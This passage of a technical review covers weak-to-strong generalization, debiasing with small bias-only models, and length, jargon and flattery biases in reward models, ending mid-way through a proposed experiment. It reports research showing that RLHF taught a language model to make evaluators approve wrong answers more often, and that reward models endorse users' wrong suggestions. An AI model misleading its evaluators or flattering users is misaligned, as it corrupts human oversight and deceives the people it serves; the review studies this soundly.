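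Mikula and colleagues found the opposite tendency in question answering. The large version of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, relied on the seven shortcuts 1.2 points less on average than the base version, though answer length was an exception. All seven shortcuts are simple patterns, so the result does not test the premise about complex ones. The theory behind DeNetDM is more favourable to that premise. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues argue that when several features predict the label equally well, deeper networks are more likely to keep the simpler one. But a supervisor's misconception may predict its labels better than the truth does, as in the three-cue example, and the theorem does not cover that case.

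None of the experiments that varied the bias-only model's capacity also varied the student's size in a controlled way. Sanh and colleagues used the same BERT student throughout their size comparison. Clark and colleagues used a different student for each task, so the task, the smaller bias-only model or the student could explain why the gain was larger on VQA-CP than on MNLI. Dagaev and colleagues found the same pattern with two students, ResNet-56 and VGG-11, but these are different architectures, not two sizes of one. Mikula and colleagues measured shortcuts in students of several sizes but debiased only one of those students.

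There is good evidence that, for a given student, a bias-only model can be too weak or too strong, and that it can become too strong while still much smaller than the student. The effect of a larger student on the range between too weak and too strong is unknown. A strong pretrained student needs the labels for little more than identifying the task, so it might still learn the task when the bias-only model removes much of the correct signal. It might also learn a reversed shortcut more quickly than BERT did, since it could more easily fit the few examples that drive the reversal.

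## Which supervisor errors a student can fit

A student can copy a systematic error only if it can tell from the input when the supervisor will make it. The argument that strong students learn the missed errors depends on assuming that they can. Evidence for the opposing argument, that strong students copy fewer errors, comes mainly from experiments with small language models as supervisors, whose mistakes larger students repeated less often. Other supervisors may make mistakes that are much easier or much harder to learn, so each argument could be right about some errors.

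### Different errors at the same accuracy

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues built a case in which the student could reproduce its supervisor exactly. Supervisors and students were both linear classifiers trained on a mid-sized language model's internal activations on SciQ, a set of science questions. Each supervisor used only the first $k$ activations as features, and each student used at least those $k$, so a student could match its supervisor by giving any extra features no weight. The supervisors trained on 10,000 correctly labelled examples and labelled another 13,000 for the students.

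The students barely improved on their supervisors and agreed with them on far more items than the supervisors got right. The extra features would have helped a student trained on correct labels, but they did little to help a student fit the supervisors' labels. Agreement still fell short of 100%, probably because the data were finite and the training included a light penalty on large weights.

The researchers then flipped a random selection of the correct labels, enough to make them exactly as accurate as the earlier set. This time the students became much more accurate than their labels. Nothing in the input predicts a random flip, so the correct label is still the more common one for any kind of question. A student that fits the labels well will therefore predict the correct label.

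They also mixed the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. A student with all the features ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. For example, if the supervisor was right on 80% of items and 10% of its labels were then flipped at random, the labels would be 74% correct, but the student would reach about 80% because it would filter out the flips and keep the supervisor's own mistakes.

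These classifiers start with no prior knowledge about the questions, unlike a pretrained model, which already tends towards the right answer. The experiment therefore tests extra capacity alone, which brings almost no gain when the supervisor's errors are easy to represent.

A second experiment used ordinary language-model students and six sets of labels. Within each dataset, all six had the same error rate as a small model's labels, but the errors fell on different items. The "ceiling model" in the table is the large model trained on correct labels.

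| Items with wrong labels | What a student must recognize to copy the errors |
|---|---|
| Those a small model gets wrong | Whatever misleads the small model |
| A random selection | Nothing in the input predicts them |
| The longest | The true answer and the length |
| The shortest | The true answer and the length |
| Those the ceiling model is least sure about | The true answer and how hard the item is |
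| Those the ceiling model gets right most confidently | The true answer and how easy the item is |

Burns and colleagues found that generalization could "vary wildly" across the six cases. The supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling are the same in every case, so differences in performance gap recovered (PGR) come only from the student's accuracy. Students generalized well when the supervisor's errors were random, and they were generally more accurate when the errors were harder to imitate.

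Students also began to learn errors on the longest items much sooner than they learned a small model's errors. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training.

A bias-only model can miss the errors on long items. Suppose a supervisor is wrong on the longest quarter of the items and right on the rest, and that the two possible answers are equally common at every length. Length then predicts when the supervisor is wrong, but not which label it gives. A length-only model fitted to the labels therefore gives both answers even odds on every item, so product-of-experts (PoE) training becomes ordinary training.

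A student that recognizes the truth but ignores length learns that the labels match the truth three times in four and answers every item correctly, while a student that also uses length copies every error. To predict these labels, the bias-only model would need the true answer as well as the length, and PoE training would then remove the truth along with the error. The grader who favours long essays is an easier case because length shifts that grader's marks in one direction.

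In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's label, so the student could match the supervisor just by copying the label from the prompt. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the loss term that encourages confident predictions.

### The part of the error that a student inherits

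*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact formula for how much of a supervisor's error reaches a student. The formula assumes squared loss and a "projection" student, which finds the best fit to its labels among all weighted sums of a fixed set of features. Ordinary linear regression with unlimited data is one such student.

Let $f$ be the true function and $e$ the supervisor's error, so that the labels are $f + e$. Let $P$ keep the part of a function that the student can represent, and let $Q$ keep the rest. The student learns $Pf + Pe$. Subtracting the truth, $f = Pf + Qf$, leaves an error of $Pe - Qf$. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add:

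$$\text{student's risk} = \|Qf\|^2 + \|Pe\|^2.$$

The student's risk, or average squared error, is $\|Qf\|^2 + \|Pe\|^2$, where $Qf$ is the part of the truth that the student can't represent and $Pe$ is the part of the supervisor's error that it can. The supervisor's risk is $\|Pe\|^2 + \|Qe\|^2$, where $Qe$ is the part of its error that the student can't represent. The student therefore beats its supervisor exactly when $\|Qe\|^2$ is larger than $\|Qf\|^2$. For students that can represent the whole truth, this is the misfit result of Charikar and colleagues.

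For example, suppose the truth consists of four independent patterns with strengths (4, 2, 1, 0), and the supervisor's errors on them are (0, 1, 1, 2). The labels then have strengths (4, 3, 2, 2), and the supervisor's risk, the sum of squared errors, is 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. A student of capacity $k$ can represent the first $k$ patterns. With $k = 2$ it learns (4, 3, 0, 0). It inherits the error of 1 on the second pattern and misses the third, which has a true strength of 1, so its risk is 1 + 1 = 2.

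Now suppose the developer knows about the error in the second pattern and subtracts it from the labels.

| $k$ | Truth missed | Error inherited | Risk | Risk after the correction | Share of inherited error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17% |

For every $k \ge 2$, the correction lowers the risk by 1, but the share of the inherited error it removes falls from 100% to 17% as $k$ grows. As in the three-cue example, the stronger student has more error left after the correction, here because it can represent the fourth pattern, which is pure error.

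PGR, computed from risk instead of accuracy, falls from 1 to 0.8, then to 0.67 and then to 0 as $k$ grows. It falls between $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ even though the risk drops from 5 to 2.

The correction is analogous to PoE training, which subtracts the bias-only model's log-odds under a different loss. In the three-cue example, the bias against short answers had been offsetting a misconception. Removing one error can expose another in this way when decisions are yes-or-no, but not under squared loss, where errors in separate patterns can't offset each other.

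Whether stronger students are worse off also depends on whether the supervisor's errors are harder to represent than the truth. In the table, students become able to represent the strongest true pattern first and the largest error last. If this order is reversed, the risks for $k = 1$ to 4 are 25, 25, 22 and 6, so the largest student is by far the best. The largest error is then the simplest pattern, and correcting it removes 100%, 80%, 67% and 67% of the error that the four students inherit.

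A supervisor's accuracy is little help in predicting which of its errors a student can fit. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the supervisors have an average risk of 5 and errors of the same sizes, but the student's risk is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the student can represent the larger error. If we know only the supervisor's risk and $\|Qf\|^2$, the student's risk can be anywhere from $\|Qf\|^2$ to the sum of the two. Burns and colleagues tested a practical counterpart with six sets of labels, although language models are not projection students.

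The formula implies that restricting the student so that it can't represent the errors should help. In the example, a student with $k = 3$ does much better than one with $k = 4$. Burns and colleagues tried several such restrictions on language models, including stronger penalties on large weights and updates limited to a few directions, and found no significant improvement. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students copy them less closely, especially early in training, but didn't improve the students' final accuracy. Burns and colleagues point out that their students were already poor at copying the labels, so restrictions might help more where students copy well.

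For other linear learners, the formula gains a term for the interaction between the supervisor's error and the learner's own bias. Li and Cai give the example of a learner that halves every label. If the true value is 1 and the supervisor labels it 2, the student correctly predicts 1. With a correct label it would predict 0.5, so correcting the supervisor's error would make this student worse. Training that starts from zero and stops early shrinks predictions in a similar way, so even a perfect correction can make a student trained this way worse.

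The theory covers students that train a linear layer on fixed features, but not full fine-tuning. Students that start with their own initial predictions need a separate analysis, so the theory can't establish whether pretraining protects strong students. All of the paper's experiments use synthetic data, and its measure of inherited error requires the correct answers, so it can't be computed from unlabelled data alone.

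### Supervisors that rely on a shortcut

Liu and colleagues studied errors that come from a misleading correlation in the data. In one of their datasets, Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The exceptions form the minority group, and a supervisor trained on such data tends to mislabel them because it partly relies on the background.

The theory distinguishes "core" features, which determine the right answer, from "group" features, which show whether an example belongs to the minority. It assumes that the supervisor's representation mixes the two more heavily than the student's does. For instance, a strong model that has learned where cows and camels live can represent "typical background" simply, while a weaker model needs a more complicated representation. Both models can represent the truth exactly, so the student's advantage comes from filtering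 out errors caused by the supervisor's limited data.

Three minority shares matter: $\eta_\ell$ in the supervisor's training data, $\eta_u$ in the data it labels for the student, and $\eta_t$ in the test data. The result is simplest when the student has plenty of labels and the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways. Up to a common factor, the excess errors are then

$$\text{supervisor: } p + r(\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + r(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2.$$

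Here $p$ is at least 2 and grows with the number of group features that the supervisor mixes in, and $r$ measures how far apart the two groups are in its representation. If the student's data have the same minority share as the supervisor's, the student's second term is zero and the student always outperforms the supervisor.

The student can have a higher error than the supervisor when the minority shares in their training data differ. Suppose $p = 2$, $r = 20$, and the supervisor was trained on data with a 40% minority share. On balanced test data, the supervisor's error is 2 + 20 × 0.01 = 2.2. A student trained on data with a 10% minority share has an error of 1 + 20 × 0.09 = 2.8, and more labels won't reduce it.

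A regression is usually most reliable near the average of its training data. A student that can't represent the supervisor's group features in effect learns the supervisor's predictions averaged over the mix of groups in the student's own training data. If that mix differs from the supervisor's, the average is less reliable, and the student inherits part of an error whose cause it can't represent. This couldn't happen in the four-pattern example because the patterns were independent.

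Liu and colleagues formed ten pairs of supervisor and student from five pretrained vision models and trained only the final layer of each model. They used Waterbirds and three other image datasets with misleading backgrounds or a misleading link between age and gender. When the supervisor had trained on balanced data, raising the minority share in the student's data increased the gain in average accuracy in 36 of 40 combinations of pair and dataset. When the supervisor had trained on biased data, raising the minority share to 50% reduced the gain in 32 of 40 combinations.

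The second result is surprising because balancing the data is a standard remedy for shortcuts. Here the supervisor labels the balanced examples, and a biased supervisor is wrong most often on minority examples. Balancing therefore probably gives the student more wrong labels as well as more examples where the shortcut fails. A developer who balanced the inputs without correcting the labels could make the student worse.

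Liu and colleagues then retrained each student on the examples it was most confident about. They also used a loss that reduces the influence of labels the student finds implausible. For an example whose given label has probability $\pi$ according to the student, the loss is

$$\frac{1 - \pi^q}{q}.$$

Its gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by $\pi^q$, where $\pi$ is the probability the student gives the label. With $q = 0.7$, one of the values they tried, a label the student gives 10% probability keeps about 20% of its ordinary gradient, and a label at 90% keeps about 93%. By contrast, PoE training gives extra weight to labels that contradict the bias-only model, including the errors that model misses.

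Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on the age and gender dataset to 11.7% on ImageNet-9, a set of images of objects on misleading backgrounds. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group rose by a relative 21%. The table shows how much each of the two components contributed, in percentage points of average accuracy across the four datasets.

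| Supervisor's training data | Student's data | Gain from the loss | Gain from selecting confident examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Biased | 1.0 to 3.5 | 2.8 to 5.0 |
| Biased | Balanced | 0.5 to 1.0 | 2.7 to 5.1 |

With a biased supervisor, most of the effect came from selection. In the plots of student confidence, the highest-confidence examples came almost entirely from the majority group, and the supervisor had labelled nearly all of them correctly. The method removed wrong labels by removing most of the exceptions to the shortcut. No one had to identify the shortcut, although the researchers had balanced, correctly labelled data for validation.

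Burns and colleagues found it less useful to select examples by the supervisor's confidence. They kept the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were only about 60% accurate but stopped helping at about 70% to 80%. A supervisor can be confident in a systematic error that a student with different tendencies may be unsure about.

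Discarding wrong labels also doesn't teach the student the right ones. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct labels, as if a filter had removed every difficult puzzle. The models improved on the full test set, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well, which fits the idea that they already had much of the necessary knowledge.

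Liu and colleagues' results support the view that a strong student can correct a supervisor's reliance on a shortcut, but their theory assumes part of that conclusion, because it defines the stronger model as one that needs no more group features than the supervisor does. The argument about residual error concerns the opposite case, in which a stronger student recognizes misleading patterns that a weaker one would miss. The experiments don't show whether this happens, because they rank models by accuracy and measure gains over the supervisor, not how often each student repeats the supervisor's mistakes.

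### Confident mistakes where the supervisor is unsure

A student can also be wrong without having copied a confident mistake from its supervisor. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in the supervisor's "blind spots", where the student is confidently wrong and the supervisor is uncertain. The supervisor was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the student was a Llama model with 8 billion. They used pairs of chatbot answers in which people had marked the safer or less harmful one.

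They trained each model either by fine-tuning on preferred answers or by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. This gave four combinations on each of two datasets. To measure a model's confidence, they took the difference between the average log-probabilities per token it gave the two answers and converted it to a number between 0 and 1. A number above 0.5 means the model gave the higher average to the answer that people preferred.

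A blind-spot error is one where the student's score is below 0.25 and the supervisor's is between 0.25 and 0.75. A broader measure also includes errors where the supervisor's score is below 0.25. Subtracting the blind-spot errors from the broader measure leaves the errors on which both models were confidently wrong. The table shows each kind as a percentage of all the student's errors.

| Dataset | Supervisor's training | Student's training | Blind-spot errors | Both confidently wrong |
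|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement | Fine-tuning | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| HH-RLHF | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement | 16.2 | 7.6 |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement | Fine-tuning | 4.0 | 9.2 |
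| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 7.3 | 22.7 |

In six of the eight settings, the two models shared confident errors more often than the student made blind-spot errors. The student may have copied the shared errors, but two models from the same family might make many of the same mistakes anyway. Blind-spot errors were most common in two settings where the student had trained by reinforcement learning, so the training method may matter as much as the supervisor's labels.

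Osooli and colleagues found that blind-spot errors were more common where the student's confidence varied more (a rank correlation of 0.93). They suggest this variation could serve as an early warning. The correlation covers only eight settings, and they describe it as exploratory. They didn't test whether reducing the variation would reduce the errors.

The larger problem is that the students were wrong on 47% to 56% of the 5,000 test pairs, close to guessing, so by this measure they had hardly learned which answers people prefer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a capable student does in its supervisor's blind spots. It also used only one pair of models, so it can't show how such errors change with student size.

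Blind-spot errors would still matter for debiasing if better students make them. If the supervisor's labels in these regions are close to random, a bias-only model has no systematic error to predict, and PoE training would prevent the student's mistake no better than ordinary training. But the supervisor labelled the pairs by answering a comparison prompt, not by using the confidence score that defines a blind spot. Its labels could therefore follow a pattern that a student could learn, even where that score is close to 0.5.

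## Whether human supervisors' errors are simple enough for a bias-only model

Most of the supervisors in these experiments were small models, and people may make different mistakes. If human labelling errors come mainly from surface preferences, such as favouring long or neatly formatted answers, a small bias-only model could predict nearly all of them, however large the student is. But it would miss any recurring mistakes that only a capable reader could predict.

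### Removing length bias from human preferences

The closest test of product-of-experts (PoE) training on human labels comes from Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*. They trained reward models on pairs of chatbot answers in which people had marked the better one. This is the kind of task on which the students of Burns and colleagues recovered little of the performance gap. A reward model scores each answer separately, and the difference between two scores gives its log-odds that a person would prefer the first. The method works as follows:

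1. Pair a student of 7 billion parameters with a bias-only model of 560 million.
2. Add random noise to the bias-only model's representation of each word, which blurs the meaning of an answer but leaves its length intact.
3. Train both models together on the human labels, with a higher learning rate for the bias-only model to favour simple patterns.
4. Discard the bias-only model and use the student's scores to train a chatbot.

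The bias-only model does not receive answer length as an input, so it may not learn length. The table shows how strongly scores from students built on three language models correlated with answer length. Spearman correlation compares rankings, and Pearson correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line.

| Student | Spearman, ordinary training | Spearman, PoE | Pearson, ordinary training | Pearson, PoE |
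|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Alpaca | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The reduction was large for BLOOMZ and small for the other two. Zero is not necessarily the right target, since longer answers may be better on average. The effect on the chatbots was clearer. Reinforcement learning lengthened the Alpaca chatbot's answers by 34% with the ordinary reward model and by 14% with the PoE reward model.

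Shen and colleagues also compared the Alpaca chatbot's answers with three alternatives. The table gives the PoE chatbot's win rate in per cent, counting a tie as half a win. AlpacaFarm is an automatic evaluation platform.

| Opponent | Human judges | AlpacaFarm | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot trained with the ordinary reward model | 57.5 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
| Chatbot before reinforcement learning | 54.2 | 59.4 | 56.4 |
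| The answer people had preferred in the dataset | 67.7 | 74.4 | 75.3 |

All three kinds of judge favoured the PoE chatbot, though human judges did so by a smaller margin and compared only a limited number of samples. The PoE chatbot beat the chatbot trained with the ordinary reward model more often than it beat the chatbot that had no reinforcement learning, so training with the ordinary reward model may have made the answers worse.

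Shen and colleagues write that their method may not completely eliminate length bias. Their causal model of the labels has a separate term for annotators' other biases and noise, such as unfair judgments about people's race or sex. The method does not target these, and a small model that reads blurred text would probably miss many of them.

An appendix reports accuracy on human labels for BLOOMZ models of four sizes.

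| Size | Bias-only model's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| 3 billion | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| 7.1 billion | 66.7% | 67.5% |

According to its caption, the table varies the size of the bias-only model, but the text describes scaling both models. The two models were probably scaled together, because an ordinary 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ reward model scored 66.9%, and if the student had stayed at that size, pairing it with the smallest bias-only model would have lowered its score by ten points. The table therefore can't show what happens when a student becomes larger relative to its bias-only model, and it doesn't report length bias at any size.

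### Fitting the length curve directly

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) later modelled length more explicitly in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They first trained an ordinary reward model, then a small network to predict its scores from answer length alone. They continued training the reward model with a penalty on any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions, updating the two models in turn. The small network is a bias-only model in the strict sense, although the method uses a penalty instead of a product.

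In the fitted curve, reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A model needs very little capacity to represent a bias this simple. The table shows the percentage of the time that the reward models agreed with people.

| Reward model | All pairs | People preferred the longer answer | People preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
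| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

People preferred the longer answer in 58% of these pairs. Judging from the table, the ordinary reward models did so in roughly two thirds of pairs, and the corrected ones in about 55%. Even a model that fits the labels well can be expected to exaggerate the preference somewhat. A model given only the lengths would do best by always choosing the longer answer, and would agree with people on 58% of pairs. The largest bias-only model of Shen and colleagues reached 66.7% on closely related data, so it had learned considerably more than length.

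The correction barely changed overall agreement with people, and it improved the chatbots. When the reward model picked the best of eight answers, GPT-4's length-adjusted preference for the chosen answers over a fixed reference rose from 68.3% to 72.6% for Qwen and from 62.9% to 66.7% for Gemma. Zhao and colleagues caution that people may genuinely prefer detail, so removing all correlation with length could go too far.

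Even for length, a single curve may be too simple. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested another published correction, which estimates the effect of length by comparing answers of similar length. On open-ended requests, it reduced the correlation between reward and length, pooled across requests, from an average of 0.32 to 0.04 in five reward models. But among answers to the same request, the four newer models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers after the correction. The right correction apparently depends on the request, which a bias-only model whose only input is length cannot take into account.

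Developers can also overcorrect for length bias. *One Bias After Another* compared wrong answers to mathematics problems with two versions of the correct answer, one concise and one more than twice as long. An older reward model favoured the long version. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, were more likely to rank the correct answer below a wrong one when the correct answer was long.

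### Several biases at once

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length and four other surface features: list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add one feature while changing as little else as possible, then compared reward models' choices with people's on 100 pairs for each feature.

To correct a reward model, they fine-tuned it on extra pairs in which they had added the unwanted feature to the worse answer. They corrected each bias separately, then length, jargon and vagueness together. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the reward models disagreed with the human majority.

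| Feature | Corrected alone | Three corrected together |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −3.4 | −3.6 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −15.1 |
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −17.9 |
| List formatting | +4.7 | – |
| Flattery | +3.8 | – |

Only the separate corrections for jargon and vagueness had confidence intervals that excluded zero. The joint correction worked about as well for length and somewhat less well for jargon and vagueness, but it used 500 examples per feature, while the separate corrections used 750 to 1,000. It lowered the score on a general benchmark by about 0.9%. One model can therefore unlearn several surface preferences together with little loss in general performance.

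These results do not show whether correcting one bias changed the others, because Bharadwaj and colleagues measured each separate correction only on the feature it targeted, and the joint correction only on its three features. For example, if the vagueness correction had increased a reward model's bias toward lists, their comparison would not have revealed it.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference models and found that none reported enough to rule out the possibility that correcting one bias had strengthened another. Twelve of the works showed that a chatbot trained or selected with the corrected reward had improved overall, but did not track its other biases. Lamparth and colleagues' own length penalty raised stated confidence but had no significant effect on flattery, so the side effects of a correction can differ from one bias to another.

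They also found a link between length and flattery in eight language models' responses to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the author were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the post. Penalising length could therefore favour flattery, and correcting for flattery might make responses longer again.

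Some biases are hard to correct for a reason other than complexity. *One Bias After Another* sorts the biases of five reward models by whether removing a single direction from a model's internal activations corrects them. This mostly corrected length bias, bias against hedged answers and preference for certain answer positions, but not the bias toward agreeing with the user. On questions that the reward models could answer correctly by themselves, they still endorsed a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time.

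A small bias-only model could probably detect when an answer agrees with the user, since it only has to compare the answer with what the user wrote. But agreement is a good sign when the user is right, and PoE training would remove that evidence too. So a bias can be hard to remove safely even when it is simple enough for a bias-only model to predict.

*One Bias After Another* found that reward models also have a subtler bias towards or against the writing styles of particular language models. On average, this bias was associated with about 1% of the variation in how a reward model ranked answers, but for some language models the figure was between 4% and 16%. No obvious feature such as length captures this bias. A small network might still learn it from examples, but the paper did not test this.

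### Whether surface preferences are human errors

A reward model's preference for a surface feature does not prove that people share it. In the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models chose the padded answer 60% of the time, while people chose it 34%. For jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%. Across the five features, the correlation between feature and preference was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

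The reward models may have learned these preferences from mostly sound labels. In a sample of their training data, people chose the answer with jargon in 54% of the pairs where only one answer had any. Ordinary answers with jargon may also be more accurate or complete, whereas the rewritten ones had only the jargon. Jargon would then be a shortcut in largely correct labels, like the word "not" in MNLI, rather than a mistake by the raters. However, the two sets of raters were different, which may explain some of the gap.

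The argument that human errors are simple draws on evidence about length, formatting and jargon. Most of that evidence concerns what reward models learn from human labels. It shows that small models can predict many of the resulting biases, but it is weaker evidence about the errors people make.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a network for each of seven preference datasets to describe the difference between two answers with a short list of features, such as "uses emojis" or "refuses the user's request". About four features applied to a typical pair. A simple classifier using these features achieved, on average, 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance in predicting which answer people preferred.

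The 67% covers correct preferences as well as mistaken ones, so it doesn't show that two thirds of human error is simple. Many of the features, such as giving direct advice, are legitimate reasons to prefer an answer. Movva and colleagues also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, because they expected correctness to dominate the labels there, so the figure leaves out the cases in which a wrong answer might fool a rater.

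One of their findings shows how a readable feature can reflect both good and bad judgments. On LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, answers that refused a request won 31 percentage points less often than others of similar length. Some refusals deserve to lose because the request was harmless, but users also voted against refusals in favour of toxic content. A bias-only model could easily learn that refusals lose, but to isolate the mistaken votes, it would also have to recognize which requests were harmful.

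### Wrong answers that people approve

How an answer is written may not be enough to judge whether it is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Shen and colleagues also used to train their chatbots. Training raised human approval without necessarily making the answers more correct. After training, evaluators' error rate on question answering rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a task-specific reward model and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general one. On programming, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Evaluators also approved wrong answers much more often.

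This experiment is the most worrying evidence about strong students. If the evaluators' mistakes had been random, training could not have exploited them. The language model learned to answer in a way that people repeatedly misjudged, so a capable model can evidently learn at least some of the pattern. The experiment does not establish that a small model would miss it. Evaluators might approve wrong answers because of a confident tone, which is easy to detect, or because of an argument whose flaw only an expert would notice.

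Reviews of other human judgments have also found many missed errors:

- *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 30 attempts by AI agents that human annotators had labelled successful, and judged 8 of them unsuccessful. Part of the disagreement may come from different standards for success.
- *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of them, while also disputing 10% of the correct assessments.
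- In *NewsBench* (2026), fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that experts had marked true and an AI judge had flagged as false. In 60% of cases the flag was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One claim said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

These figures come from selected or artificial cases, so they are not general rates of human error. The missile claim still illustrates why some mistakes are hard to predict. Its length and style don't suggest that it is false, and a bias-only model would need information about which restrictions had expired.

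Expert-written solutions can also be wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, with answers that a computer could check. They at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when they consulted the physicists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and the model's answer was correct in each case. After the corrections, the model had solved 49 of the 50 problems. Chandra and colleagues do not say how many solutions needed correcting. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also reports that expert re-grading exposed broken evaluations in leading physics benchmarks.

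It would be almost impossible for a small bias-only model to predict an error of this kind, because finding it means redoing the calculation. But that doesn't make it the kind of residual error that matters for the student. If a physicist drops a factor of two in one problem, there may be no pattern that predicts similar slips in others. A student trained on many solutions could treat the error as noise, much as the students of Burns and colleagues filtered out random wrong labels. The danger is a mistake that recurs, such as using an approximation wherever it looks plausible, including where it fails. Chandra and colleagues do not report whether the errors they found followed such patterns.

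The physics result also supports the view that strong students copy fewer errors, because the model reached the right answers where the experts had not. However, the model had not trained on the faulty solutions, so the result does not show whether it would have kept its own answers after such training.

### How much of human error each kind makes up

None of these studies divides human labelling errors into those that a surface feature predicts, those that recur for subtler reasons and those that are effectively random. There is consequently no estimate of how much human error a small bias-only model could cover. The available percentages measure different things:

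| Figure | Why it is not the share of human error that is simple |
|---|---|
| People preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs | Longer answers are sometimes better |
| A few readable features gave 67% of a reward model's gain over chance | The features also predict sound preferences, and the data exclude questions with correct answers |
| Evaluators erred on up to 58.5% of question-answering judgments after RLHF | Nobody tested which of these errors a small model could predict |
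| Experts missed 56% of planted errors | Researchers chose the errors, and their frequency in ordinary work is unknown |

How well a bias-only model captures supervisors' errors probably depends on the task. When people choose between two acceptable chatbot answers, style can influence them more, and surface features predict much of what they choose. People checking a program or a physics calculation can err by misjudging a single step. A small bias-only model is therefore easier to justify for everyday chat than for work that people struggle to check, where they would most need a student to outperform them.

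Even an accurate estimate for one dataset might not hold for later data. In the RLHF experiment, the training that raised approval also raised evaluators' error rates. If a developer removes the rewards for length and formatting, a chatbot can still gain approval through plausible mistakes, and these may account for a larger share of the errors people make when labeling its new answers. A bias-only model fitted to the earlier labels would have had few examples of such errors to learn from.

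## How to test whether debiasing weakens as students grow

One experiment could settle much of the disagreement about stronger students, but no published study appears to have run it. It would hold the bias-only model fixed, train students of increasing capability on a weak supervisor's labels with product-of-experts (PoE) training, and count which supervisor errors each student repeats. Existing work covers parts of this design:

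- Burns and colleagues varied the student's size and counted repeated errors, but used no bias-only model.
- Sanh and colleagues varied the bias-only model's size, but kept one student and trained it on largely correct labels.
- Liu and colleagues trained ten pairs of models on data with misleading correlations, but their remedy was to retrain on confident examples.
- Mathew used a fixed bias-only model, but only one student, with 14 million parameters. The method is also not strictly a product, because it weights each example according to the bias-only model's confidence.

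*Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) tested models on questions that contain several biases at once. Larger models generally did better, but debiasing methods did poorly on questions with five biases. These findings don't show whether the methods help large models less than small ones.

### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative. Students judge whether answers to factual questions are true, and half of the answers are. The supervisor is a program with access to the truth, so the researchers control every error. It approves all true answers and rejects false ones, except that it approves 80% of the false answers that have one of these features:

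- **Length.** The answer is long, which a word count can detect.
- **Pronoun.** A pronoun in the answer refers to the second of two people named before it, which takes careful reading to detect.
- **Birth date.** The answer is about an obscure person born before 1900, and nothing in the text hints at the date. Only large students know enough to detect this.

Each feature occurs in a fifth of the true answers and a fifth of the false ones, and no answer has more than one. Each feature therefore causes errors on 8% of all items, so the supervisor's accuracy is 76%. All three features push the supervisor towards approval, because a word count couldn't predict the errors on long items if they went equally often in both directions.

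The researchers would vary three things:

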